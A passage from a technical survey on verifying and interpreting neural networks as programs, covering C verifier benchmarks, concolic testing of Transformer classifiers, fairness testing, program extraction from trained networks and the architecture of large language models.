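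PeSCo's ten errors are the most dangerous because it called unsafe programs safe. All the other errors were false alarms. An engineer can detect a false alarm by running the program on the input that supposedly causes the failure, if the tool supplies that input. CBMC does, and when Manino and colleagues ran some of its inputs on networks that encode logic formulas, the outputs did not break the rule being checked. Pinaka does not supply these inputs, so its false alarms are harder to detect.

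### How success falls with size

The tools did best on small pieces of a network. The table shows the percentage of tasks in each category that the average tool solved correctly or incorrectly:

| Category | Tasks | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with bounded slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
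| Networks encoding logic formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a pattern | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Even the single layers use vectors of only 2 to 10 numbers. CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the control tasks, and it solved 80 of them.

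ESBMC has difficulty even with small networks. Among the networks that encode logic formulas, it solved all 12 tasks with five inputs, four of the 12 with eight inputs, and none with 13 or more. The five-input networks have between 122 and 322 weights and biases. Among the networks with bounded slope, ESBMC solved ten of the 18 tasks on the smallest networks, which have fewer than 80 weights and biases. It also solved six tasks on larger ones, all of them unsafe, where a single counterexample is enough. ESBMC's limit is therefore far below the 170,000 parameters of the largest network in the benchmark.

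### Supplying the missing mathematical functions

Many of the false alarms occur because activation functions such as tanh call C's standard mathematical library, and verifiers often lack the code for that library's functions. CBMC, for instance, usually lets such a function return any number, or any number in a plausible range. It can then report a failure that depends on a value the real function would never return.

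To supply the missing code, Manino and colleagues tried adding two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. Adding MUSL reduced CBMC's incorrect verdicts from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But incorrect verdicts rose from 0 to 17 for CPAChecker, from 10 to 45 for PeSCo and from 0 to 3 for ESBMC. 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer no longer returned a verdict on any of the 912 tasks, including those that did not need the library.

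Across all eight tools, supplying the functions from MUSL reduced incorrect verdicts from 225 to 95, but also reduced correct ones from 793 to 716. CORE-MATH had a similar effect, with 103 incorrect and 718 correct verdicts. Both libraries thus removed many false alarms but did not help the tools solve more tasks overall, and the added code gives a verifier more to analyse. Only 180 of the tasks call these functions. ReLU networks don't need them, so for those networks the main obstacle is still size.

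### Progress between versions

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the benchmark, which had 607 tasks. All six verifiers in the preliminary test gave many wrong answers. The tasks then became part of SV-COMP 2024, and developers fixed many of the errors before the competition.

For a longer view, Manino and colleagues ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the 912 newer tasks:

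| Version | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

ESBMC's high scores of 2022 and 2023 came from a bug that made it report "safe" far too often. About half of the programs are safe, so many of those reports happened to be correct. Nobody noticed the bug until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared.

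Manino and colleagues describe the overall pattern as uneven but constant improvement. The table shows improvement in reliability, from 83 errors in the 2018 version to none in the 2026 version, but the two versions solved almost the same number of tasks. Some other verifiers improved after the newer tasks entered SV-COMP 2026, but the effect was smaller than in 2024.

### Specialised network verifiers

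Verifiers designed for neural networks handle much larger problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. The benchmark networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters.

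These totals cannot be compared directly with the NeuroCodeBench results, because the tasks differ and most of the network verifiers used graphics processors. The 331 tasks that NeuroCodeBench took from VNN-COMP allow a closer comparison. Network verifiers had already provided the answers to these tasks, while CBMC solved 80 of the C versions and the other seven software verifiers solved none.

Like FocusBranch, the best network verifiers use linear bounds to avoid following every path. They consider a ReLU's on and off states separately only when the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds. A C verifier, by contrast, also has to model the rounding of each addition and multiplication, and details such as memory use.

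Many network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so floating-point rounding can invalidate their proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes an early method for finding inputs that contradict the proofs of two verifiers in this way. Rounding also affects how VNN-COMP judges disagreements, because it can determine which tool appears to be right when one reports a proof and another reports a counterexample close to the boundary.

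The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the judging repeatable but do not settle such cases for other software or hardware.

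Some specialised tools do account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, state that its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Murray also built a certifier that calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and certifies an image only if the correct label's lead is large enough to absorb the error. It rejected every false guarantee he had found and took milliseconds per image. On most of the networks he tested, it certifies slightly fewer images than the exact-arithmetic method, but the loss is larger on CIFAR-10. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks and one kind of property, but for that property it provides the floating-point guarantee that general C verifiers could rarely give for a whole network.

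## Transformer classifiers in a Python concolic tester

Most of the systems described so far handle ReLU networks, whose translated programs compute a linear formula on each path. In Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the formulas are nonlinear because the main component, attention, multiplies computed values by one another and applies exponentials. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewrote attention as ordinary loops and comparisons so that they could test small Transformer image classifiers with PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python. A 2026 revision adds larger models.

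### Attention and softmax

A Transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, and in an image classifier it can be a piece of the picture. An attention layer lets each token draw on information from the others. It uses learned weights to compute three lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, it then does the following:

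1. It compares the token's query with every token's key. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives a score, which the layer divides by a constant.
2. It applies softmax to the row of scores, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It uses these weights to average the values of all the tokens.

Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total for the row. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. DeepCheck could leave softmax out of its translation because softmax was the network's last step and did not change which label scored highest. In attention, later layers depend on the exact weights, so a translator has to handle softmax.

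Although none of these steps needs an if-statement, a precaution against overflow adds branches. The exponential of a score above about 709 is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number. Programs therefore find the largest score in each row and subtract it from every score in that row before applying the exponential. A simple loop finds the largest score by starting with the first and replacing it whenever a later one is larger, which takes one comparison for each remaining score.

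### How PyCT records a path

PyCT replaces the numbers to be varied with concolic objects. Each object holds a concrete value and a symbolic expression, such as 2 and v. Adding 1 to this object gives a new one that holds 3 and v + 1. When the program reaches an if-statement, Python calls a method on the object to determine whether the condition is true. *Concolixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) explains that this method also records the condition as a path constraint.

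PyCT then follows the usual concolic loop. It keeps the path constraints for untried branches in a queue, solves them one at a time, and stops when a new input changes the label.

The method works only while values remain objects that carry symbolic expressions, and a call to an outside library may return a plain number instead. *Concolic Testing with Profiler* describes a program that checks a password by its hash. The hash function returns an ordinary string, so the solver cannot relate the result to the password. Numerical libraries cause the same problem for neural networks, so Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) rewrote convolutional and recurrent layers as plain Python loops in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*. Hong and colleagues later did the same for attention.

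### A run with two tokens

Hong and colleagues demonstrate the method on an input of two tokens, each a single number. The tokens are 2 and 1, and PyCT makes the first one symbolic, calling it v. The model's weights give:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | (v + 1, v + 1) | (2v + 2, v + 1) | (v + 1, 2v + 2) |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |

Multiplying queries by keys gives the scores below. The layer also divides each score by √2, which does not affect the comparisons.

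| Row | Score for token v | Score for token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token v | 3v² + 6v + 3 = 27 | 6v + 6 = 18 |
| Token 1 | 6v + 6 = 18 | 12 |

The search for the maximum makes one comparison in each row. In the row for token 1, it tests whether 12 > 6v + 6. This is false when v is 2, so PyCT queues a formula that requires it to be true. The solver returns v = −3. PyCT runs the model on the tokens −3 and 1, and the label changes.

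The other row tests whether 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, which is true only when v is between −1 and 1. Unlike the tests in a translated ReLU network, this one contains v², because the query and the key both depend on v. Each score is still a short formula as long as only one input is symbolic.

### Frozen exponentials

The solver cannot handle Python's exponential function, so PyCT discards the symbolic expression at that point and keeps only the concrete value. In the example, the attention weights become constants even though they depend on v. In the row for token 1, the weights are 0.986 on token v and 0.014 on token 1. PyCT's formula for this row's output after the layer's last weighted sum is 2.958v + 4.042.

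The formula is correct at v = 2, where it gives 9.958, but it can be far off elsewhere. At v = −3, it gives about −4.8, while the real model outputs 7 because nearly all the weight in this row has moved to token 1. The formula's slope is wrong even at v = 2, where the true slope is about 3.14, because it ignores the effect of v on the weights. By contrast, DeepCheck's formula for a ReLU network is exact for every input that follows the path.

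The scores in the first attention layer are computed before any exponential, so comparisons between them are exact, and the solution v = −3 reverses the intended branch. Constraints from later layers contain the error from the exponential. An input that solves one of them may follow a different path from the one PyCT targeted, and a report that no solution exists does not prove that the branch is unreachable.

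PyCT runs the original model on every proposed input, so every label change it reports is real. This check cannot find attacks that the solver missed because its constraints are approximate, so a failed search is no evidence of robustness.

### Which branch to try next

A run can leave thousands of formulas in the queue, and the order in which PyCT solves them matters. The simplest rule is to solve them in the order they arrived. Hong and colleagues instead rank them using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory, which average the effect of adding one input over all combinations of the others.

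To score a neuron inside the network, PyCT treats the layers after it as a separate model, calculates the neuron's SHAP value for each output, and averages the absolute values. A branch's influence is the average score of the neurons associated with it. The revised version combines this influence with a penalty for path length, so PyCT tends to try branches with fewer conditions before them. The setting α determines the balance, from influence alone at 0 to path length alone at 1.

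On a model with two attention layers, Hong and colleagues compared the settings on 100 images with a limit of 1,800 seconds:

| Order of the queue | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 56 of 100 |
| Influence and path length | 60 of 100 |
| Path length alone | 60 of 100 |
| Influence alone | 40 of 100 |

The combined ranking also reduced the median time from 467.7 to 230.1 seconds. But SHAP did not increase the number of labels changed, since preferring short paths was enough to reach 60, and using SHAP alone changed fewer labels than not ranking.

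Part of the reason may be how PyCT assigns influence in attention layers. It associates every comparison used to find a row's maximum with the whole row, so they all get the same influence and SHAP cannot rank them. PyCT also calculates the SHAP values once, before the concolic search, and does not update them for new inputs.

The ranking did better on a convolutional network for MNIST with 678 parameters, where each ReLU branch belongs to a single neuron. In the 2025 version of the paper, PyCT could change up to eight pixels and had 1,800 seconds per image. It changed the label for 39 of 99 images with SHAP ranking and for 15 in order of arrival. DeepConcolic succeeded on 94 of 100 images when it minimised the number of changed pixels, but it altered the images heavily. When it minimised the largest change to any pixel, it succeeded on one.

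The earlier Transformer results were less favourable to the ranking than the paper's summary suggests. On a one-layer model for Fashion-MNIST, changing one pixel succeeded on 67 of 100 images with the ranking and 65 without it. On a two-layer model, searching in order of arrival succeeded on 11 of 29 images, while a ranked search that also limited the time for building each constraint succeeded on 7. Some constraints in the last layers exceeded a gigabyte, which could stall the tool.

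A gigabyte is surprisingly large for a search with one unknown pixel. With the attention weights frozen, each value in this two-layer model is at most a quadratic in that pixel, so three coefficients can describe it. Much of the gigabyte is probably unsimplified notation. DeepCheck avoided this problem by storing coefficients as it ran, and the same approach might speed up PyCT.

### Results on larger Transformers

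The main experiment in the revised version used five models trained on CIFAR-10, with 108,000 to 15 million parameters. Hong and colleagues tested 100 images on each model, making one number in each image symbolic and allowing 900 seconds per image. PyCT changed the label in 300 of the 500 cases.

They compared this with differential evolution, which starts with a set of candidate changes, combines them at random and keeps the ones that work best. Under the same one-pixel restriction, differential evolution changed the label in 75 cases. Setting the pixel that PyCT had used to random values succeeded only 1–5% of the time, so PyCT does not succeed merely by choosing a pixel where almost any change would work.

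Neither baseline uses the weights, whereas PyCT has full access to them. As with NeuroSPF's one-pixel attack, trying all 256 levels of the coordinate would be simpler than using a solver and would find every attack that an ordinary image file can represent.

The largest model has 15 million parameters, but that count is also a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour PyCT can explore. PyCT varies one input coordinate and fixes the rest, so the search covers one straight line through the input space. More parameters make each run slower and add branches, but the solver still has only one unknown.

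### What a path through attention means

In a ReLU network, each path corresponds to a linear region, and crossing into another region usually changes the formula. The comparisons in softmax do not divide the input space this way. Subtracting the largest score in a row, m, divides each exponential and their sum by eᵐ, so m cancels out and the weights stay the same. Apart from rounding, subtracting any other number would also leave them unchanged.

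In the two-token example, the comparison in the row for token 1 changes its outcome at v = 1. The weight on token v changes smoothly across this boundary, from about 0.40 at v = 0.9 to exactly 0.50 at v = 1 and about 0.60 at v = 1.1, and the same formula applies on both sides.

The branch does show which of the two tokens has the larger weight, but with more tokens, the path is less closely tied to the position of the largest weight. A row of ten scores has ten possible positions for the maximum, but the nine comparisons in the loop have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of outcomes. The rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) have their maximum in the same place, yet they take different paths because the running maximum changes twice in the first row and once in the second.

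Path coverage of attention therefore depends on how the programmer wrote softmax. A program could compute the same weights without subtracting the maximum, as long as the scores were small enough to avoid overflow. Its attention layers would then have no branches, so a single test would cover them completely. Branches from any ReLUs elsewhere in the model would still correspond to real changes in the formula being computed.

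Yu and colleagues deliberately added branches of this kind to make the solver produce inputs that push the activation function tanh to its extremes. Their code for tanh checks whether the input is 0, at least 3, or at most −3, but returns the same formula in every case. The comparisons in attention help PyCT in much the same way, by giving the solver varied inputs to propose, some of which change the label. High coverage of these branches would show that the tests had exercised the code for finding a maximum, but not that they had covered the model's different behaviours.

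The 2025 version also found that 245 of the MNIST network's 4,430 neurons ranked in the top fifth of their layer for more than half of the successful attacks, and it interprets them as a shared "decision logic". Neurons that matter for most images would recur in the same way, so the count cannot support a claim about attacks without a comparison with ordinary images.

### Testing for individual fairness

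Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) use PyCT to test individual fairness in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*. They call a classifier individually fair if changing only a person's protected attributes, such as race, age or sex, never changes its label. Two inputs that differ only in those attributes but receive different labels are a witness of unfairness.

PyCT can search for a witness by starting with one person's data and making the protected attributes symbolic, but this covers only that person. PyFair, an extension of PyCT, removes this restriction by joining two copies of the network. The copies share the unprotected inputs but have separate protected ones, and a final comparison returns 1 if the two copies output different labels. The original classifier has a witness exactly when the joined network returns 1 for some input in which the two copies' protected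 values differ.

Suppose x1 is protected in the example network from the earlier sections, and outputs above 1.5 again count as "high". The joined network takes x1, x2 and a second value for x1. With inputs 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it outputs 1.6 and 1.3. The classifier is unfair because changing x1 alone changes the label from "high" to "low", a change that DeepCheck missed.

The experiments use fully connected networks trained on census, bank-marketing and credit data. For each of 25 models, Huang and colleagues gave PyCT up to 1,500 starting inputs and compared it with Fairify, a verifier that also uses a solver. They separately estimated each model's bias by sampling inputs and changing the protected attribute at random. The table shows in how many models each method found a case of unfairness:

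| Data and protected attribute | Models | Random sampling | Fairify | PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 12 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Credit, sex | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 19 | 19 | 23 |

PyCT found a witness in five models where Fairify did not, and Fairify found one in another model where PyCT did not. The comparison is uneven, because Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds, while PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel and recorded more than 36,000 seconds on one successful search. Random sampling had also found unfair cases in all five models that Fairify missed. PyCT improved on sampling only in four bank-marketing models where the sampled bias was zero, and Fairify found witnesses in those too.

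PyFair then searched 17 joined networks with two or three protected attributes at once and found witnesses in 15. It also tested a census model before and after retraining with three methods for reducing bias. Retraining lowered the sampled bias from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found a witness in every version. This confirms that the retrained models are unfair in some cases, which the sampling had already shown. PyFair took about four to seven hours on each retrained model.

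A solver, unlike sampling, can prove that no witness exists. It can do so here because the networks use ReLUs and the final decision can be written as a comparison with a threshold, which makes PyFair's constraints exact apart from rounding. If PyFair explores every path and finds no witness, the encoded classifier is fair for all permitted inputs.

Huang and colleagues tried this on five credit models that they had made fair by setting the weights from the protected attribute to zero. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, PyFair proved one model fair in 40 seconds and another in 1,798, but reached no conclusion on the other three. Joining two copies of a model doubles the number of ReLUs and so squares the number of possible activation patterns. An engineer could see immediately from the zero weights that all five models are fair. PyFair would not have this simple structure to work with if a model's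 fairness depended on weights that cancel out.

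## Recovering short programs instead of exact ones

An exact translation is about as long as the network, and an exact decision tree can be even longer. But the task the network learned may need only a few lines of code. Several research groups have tried to recover such short programs, which are not guaranteed to match the network.

The example network shows what this trade involves. As before, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and outputs above 1.5 count as "high". A program with one test comes close to reproducing the labels:

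```python
def short(x1, x2):
    return "high" if x1 + x2 > 1.5 else "low"
```

This program has two paths instead of four, and it agrees with the network on about 97% of the square of possible inputs. The tests A = (1, 0.8) and B = (0, 0.5) cover both of its paths, and the network labels both tests as the program does. Symbolic execution can also prove that swapping x1 and x2 never changes the program's answer. The swap can change the network's answer, because the network outputs 1.2 ("low") for (1, 0.6) and 1.6 ("high") for (0.6, 1). Full coverage of the short program gives no information about the inputs where it disagrees with the network, which make up about 3% of the square.

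### How MIPS extracts a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) present MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. In MIPS, one small ReLU network computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current item, and another computes the output from the hidden state. The system works in four steps:

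1. It trains networks of different sizes, looking for the smallest one that makes no errors on the test data.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts the hidden state to a simpler form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It converts the hidden states to bits or integers. This turns the network into a finite state machine, which moves between a limited number of states according to a lookup table.
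4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

The second step can make the program much simpler. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a program whose variables started at values such as 198 and 483 and went through long updates. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

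In the third step, MIPS looks for regular spacing between hidden-state values. If the values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so they can represent the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of assigning bit pairs to the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program.

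With clearer variable names and a few redundant lines removed, that program is:

```python
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    total = []
    for i in range(10):
        total.append(carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i])
        carry = int(carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1)
    return total
```

The lists s and t hold the bits of the two numbers, lowest first, and ^ is exclusive or. At each position, the program adds two bits and the carry from the previous position. People add the same way on paper, but nobody gave MIPS this algorithm. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only where the network and the program agree. For ten-bit numbers, an engineer could check this agreement by running both on all 1,048,576 possible pairs.

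### Where MIPS succeeds and fails

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, the comparison model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The comparison shows that the two methods had different strengths in early 2024, but the 13 tasks were not necessarily hard. GPT-4 Turbo failed to find the rule "add the last two numbers" but found "add the last seven". It also had only lists of ten numbers to work from and three attempts at each task, while the networks trained on thousands of examples at a time.

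The success rate also depends on how Michaud and colleagues chose the tasks. They dropped any task their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure extraction only from networks that had learned their task perfectly.

They found two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers in the lookup table. A person could still recognise the rule from such a table, but MIPS looks for a formula that fits every entry. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of two numbers. Other networks did not behave like finite state machines. Those trained to find the most frequent number in a list, for example, stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot convert to integers.

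### A hash function inside a network

A person can sometimes recognise an algorithm where an automatic search fails. The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, including all its weights, and asked what it did. The network took a short text as input and returned 0 for almost every text. It had about 2,500 layers, and its designers had set the weights by hand, all as whole numbers, instead of training it.

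A student named Alex began with the last two layers, which compare 16 computed numbers with 16 stored ones. For each computed number v and stored number x, they calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the network returns 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

To find a text that produced a match, Alex wrote the network as an integer program, with linear constraints and an extra integer variable for the state of each ReLU. The solver did not finish, even after he merged redundant neurons to cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. He then worked out the range of values each node could take and gave the problem to a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false variables. After a day it had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it got no further.

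Alex then considered what a puzzle designer would choose to resist such a search. One candidate was a hash function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The layer widths supported this idea, because they repeated in 32 identical blocks of 48. He ran several common hash functions on the same texts as the network and found that MD5's results matched the second-to-last layer. The 16 stored numbers were the MD5 hash of a secret phrase, which he found by trying pairs of English words from a large enough list.

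Recognising MD5 explained the network but did not make it easier to reverse. A symbolic execution engine would also struggle to reverse a short MD5 program, because the function itself is hard to reverse, however short the code. Guessing worked because the designers had deliberately chosen a simple phrase.

The network also failed to match MD5 on texts longer than 32 characters, because a circuit in its first seven layers stored the length of the text incorrectly. Jane Street had not intended this bug. An analyst who tested only shorter texts would have concluded that the network and MD5 were identical. Alex traced the error and worked out how to modify MD5 to reproduce it, but the modified program is longer.

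### Why compiled networks are easier than trained ones

The puzzle network was decipherable partly because its designers had built it from a known algorithm. A research tool called Tracr builds such networks automatically. It compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a Transformer, into the weights of a Transformer. Because every network comes with its source code, researchers can generate many examples for training a decompiler.

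One such decompiler was a Transformer trained on about 550,000 examples. Seventy-three percent of its programs computed the same function as the original source code, although many arranged the steps differently. The decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translated, so the approach would require a great deal of compute for large models.

Its success also may not carry over to trained networks. Tracr's weight matrices are mostly zeros arranged in regular patterns, while training tends to spread a computation over many weights and can store several features in the same neurons. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar contrast in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They asked AI models to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, with no training, and compared the results with a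 network trained by trial and error:

| Network | Weights used | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

Both AI models then translated Astra's network back into Python. They had its weights and a description of the game but were not allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

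Trained networks were much harder to interpret. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and asked Astra what the networks did. It recovered where objects appear on the board but missed most of the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole.

### Programs from trained Transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far for Transformers trained in the usual way. The method translates a Transformer into a dialect of RASP and then shortens the resulting program. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Before it is shortened, the program has a separate variable for each route information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth.

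To shorten the program, the method removes parts that have little effect on the output and replaces learned matrices with standard operations where it can. The program must still match the model's answers on at least 90% of random test inputs. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a text, this reduced 16,201,616 lines to three. The short program calculates each symbol's share of the text and picks the largest.

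Another program handles strings of brackets nested at most four deep. At each point, the model must list the symbols that could come next. The program allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are still open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. A reader can check these rules without knowing the model's weights.

Huang and colleagues trained small models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 150. At least one model handled the longer inputs on eight of the tasks and 14 of the languages. The method recovered a program for each of those eight tasks and for nine of those 14 languages. It also failed on the three tasks and three languages where no model handled the longer inputs.

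These failures may mean that the models had not learned a short algorithm. The researchers also examined six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. The method succeeded on three when the researchers required a match only on inputs of up to 50 symbols. The other three apparently did something complicated even on the inputs they handled well.

The 90% threshold is loose for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the model from its program. A program that passes can disagree with the model on one random input in ten, and on rare kinds of input it could be wrong every time.

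Another way to get short programs is to design the network to yield them. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe a Transformer in which each attention head learns to copy a single number and each small sub-network usually combines two numbers. After training, their system fits a formula to each part. On 24 tasks with integer outputs, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, its programs were fully accurate on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. It also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot represent.

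One of its programs tests whether the last two bits, x and y, differ. Multiplying out the published code gives approximately 0.99x + 0.99y − 2xy + 0.01, which Zhang and colleagues simplify to x + y − 2xy. The simplified formula solves the task exactly but no longer matches the network's computation.

So far, programs have replaced only some parts of language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used one language model to write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of other models. Replacing a quarter of the attention heads in three models raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. But in one of the models, deleting the heads that were easiest to imitate did no more harm than replacing them, so those programs may describe heads that contribute very little.

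### Checking the program against the network

Once a program is short, automatic tools can often analyse it completely. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) do this for C-RASP, a dialect of RASP based on counting. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful verifiers. These can check, for instance, whether two programs accept the same strings. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, although no method can settle such questions for every C-RASP program. Jiang and colleagues learn their programs from examples rather than from a network's weights, so a proof about a program does not by itself apply to any trained model.

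To apply a proof about the short program to the network, an analyst has to show that the two agree. For a ReLU network, a solver can search each path for an input on which they disagree. In the example, on the path where h1 and h2 are both on, the short program answers "high" if x1 + x2 > 1.5, and the network answers "low" if 2·x2 ≤ 1.5. The input (1, 0.6) meets both conditions, so the two disagree there.

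Requiring x2 > 0.75 as well as x1 + x2 > 1.5 repairs the program, which then gives the same label as the network on all four paths. The repaired program is still shorter than the exact translation because it reproduces only the label, not the score. Any property of the labels that an analyst proves for this program also holds for the network.

Proving agreement in this way means analysing every path of the network, which the short program was supposed to avoid. If the network has too many paths, the analyst has to compare the program and the network on a sample of inputs, which can easily miss a rare disagreement like the puzzle network's error on long texts.

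## Large language models

A large language model is a Transformer that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Anyone who has the weights could write the model out as a program of loops and arithmetic, as Hong and colleagues did with small image classifiers. But the program would be enormous and have few of the if-statements that make a translated ReLU network useful to analyse.

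### Counting the units in Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a convenient example because its configuration is public. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, 2026, and those of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Nearly all of its layers are mixtures of experts, which contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

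Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page gives the numbers needed to count the feed-forward units:

- The model has 93 layers, one of which is an ordinary dense layer.
- In each of the other 92, the router selects 16 of 896 experts, and two shared experts process every token.
- Each expert has 3,072 units.

If the shared experts are as wide as the others, a token passes through 92 × 18 × 3,072 = 5,087,232 units, not counting the dense layer. If these were ReLUs, they would have 2^5,087,232 on/off patterns, a number with about 1.5 million digits. Most of the patterns would be infeasible, but even if only one in 10^1,000,000 could occur, the number left would have more than 500,000 digits. By comparison, the larger of the two networks whose paths Böing and colleagues listed had 38 ReLUs.

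A ReLU network the size of a large language model would have too many paths to list, but an analyst could still follow one path and compute the formula for a single input, as DeepCheck does. In current language models, the activation functions and attention layers prevent even that.

### Activation functions without branches

K3's activation function is called SiTU-GLU, where GLU stands for gated linear unit. A gated unit computes two weighted sums, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the results. In SwiGLU, a widely used version, the activation function is SiLU. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a MiniMax M2 model, another open-weight language model, also specifies SiLU:

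```python
def silu(z):
    return z / (1 + exp(-z))
```

The GELU activation function, which BERT and GPT-2 use, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its graph looks like that of a ReLU with the corner rounded off. GELU doesn't need an if-statement, so every input takes the same path through this part of the program. A single test therefore gives 100% branch and path coverage here. Symbolic execution returns the path condition "true" and a formula as long as the network.

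If the three ReLUs in the example network were SiLUs, input A = (1, 0.8) alone would cover the program completely. Raising x1 slightly from A raises the output, so the test at A satisfies the rule that raising x1 must never lower the output. Raising x1 from D = (0.5, 0) still lowers the output, but the coverage score does not indicate that D needs testing.

One workaround is to approximate the SiLU curve with straight segments. A plain ReLU differs from SiLU by up to 0.28. Keeping the error below 0.001 takes about 160 equal segments between −10 and 10, or roughly 40 if the segments are shorter where the curve bends most. Each unit then has about 40 branches instead of ReLU's two. The errors also pass through later layers, so an analyst has to bound their combined effect before applying a proof about the approximation to the real model.

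Another option is to count a unit as "on" when its value exceeds a chosen threshold. This requires no change to the model, but the threshold is arbitrary because the computation doesn't change there.

Developers can also train a model with ReLUs, as Meta did with its OPT language models. This restores branches, but if the ReLU model is a retrained copy of another model, the results apply only to the copy. A gated unit with a ReLU still multiplies two weighted sums whenever the ReLU is active, so its output is quadratic in its inputs even on a single path.

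### Products and divisions

Attention adds more multiplication because the queries, keys and values it combines all depend on the input. Even without softmax, the output of one attention layer would be cubic in its inputs. Two layers would give a degree of nine, and ten would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

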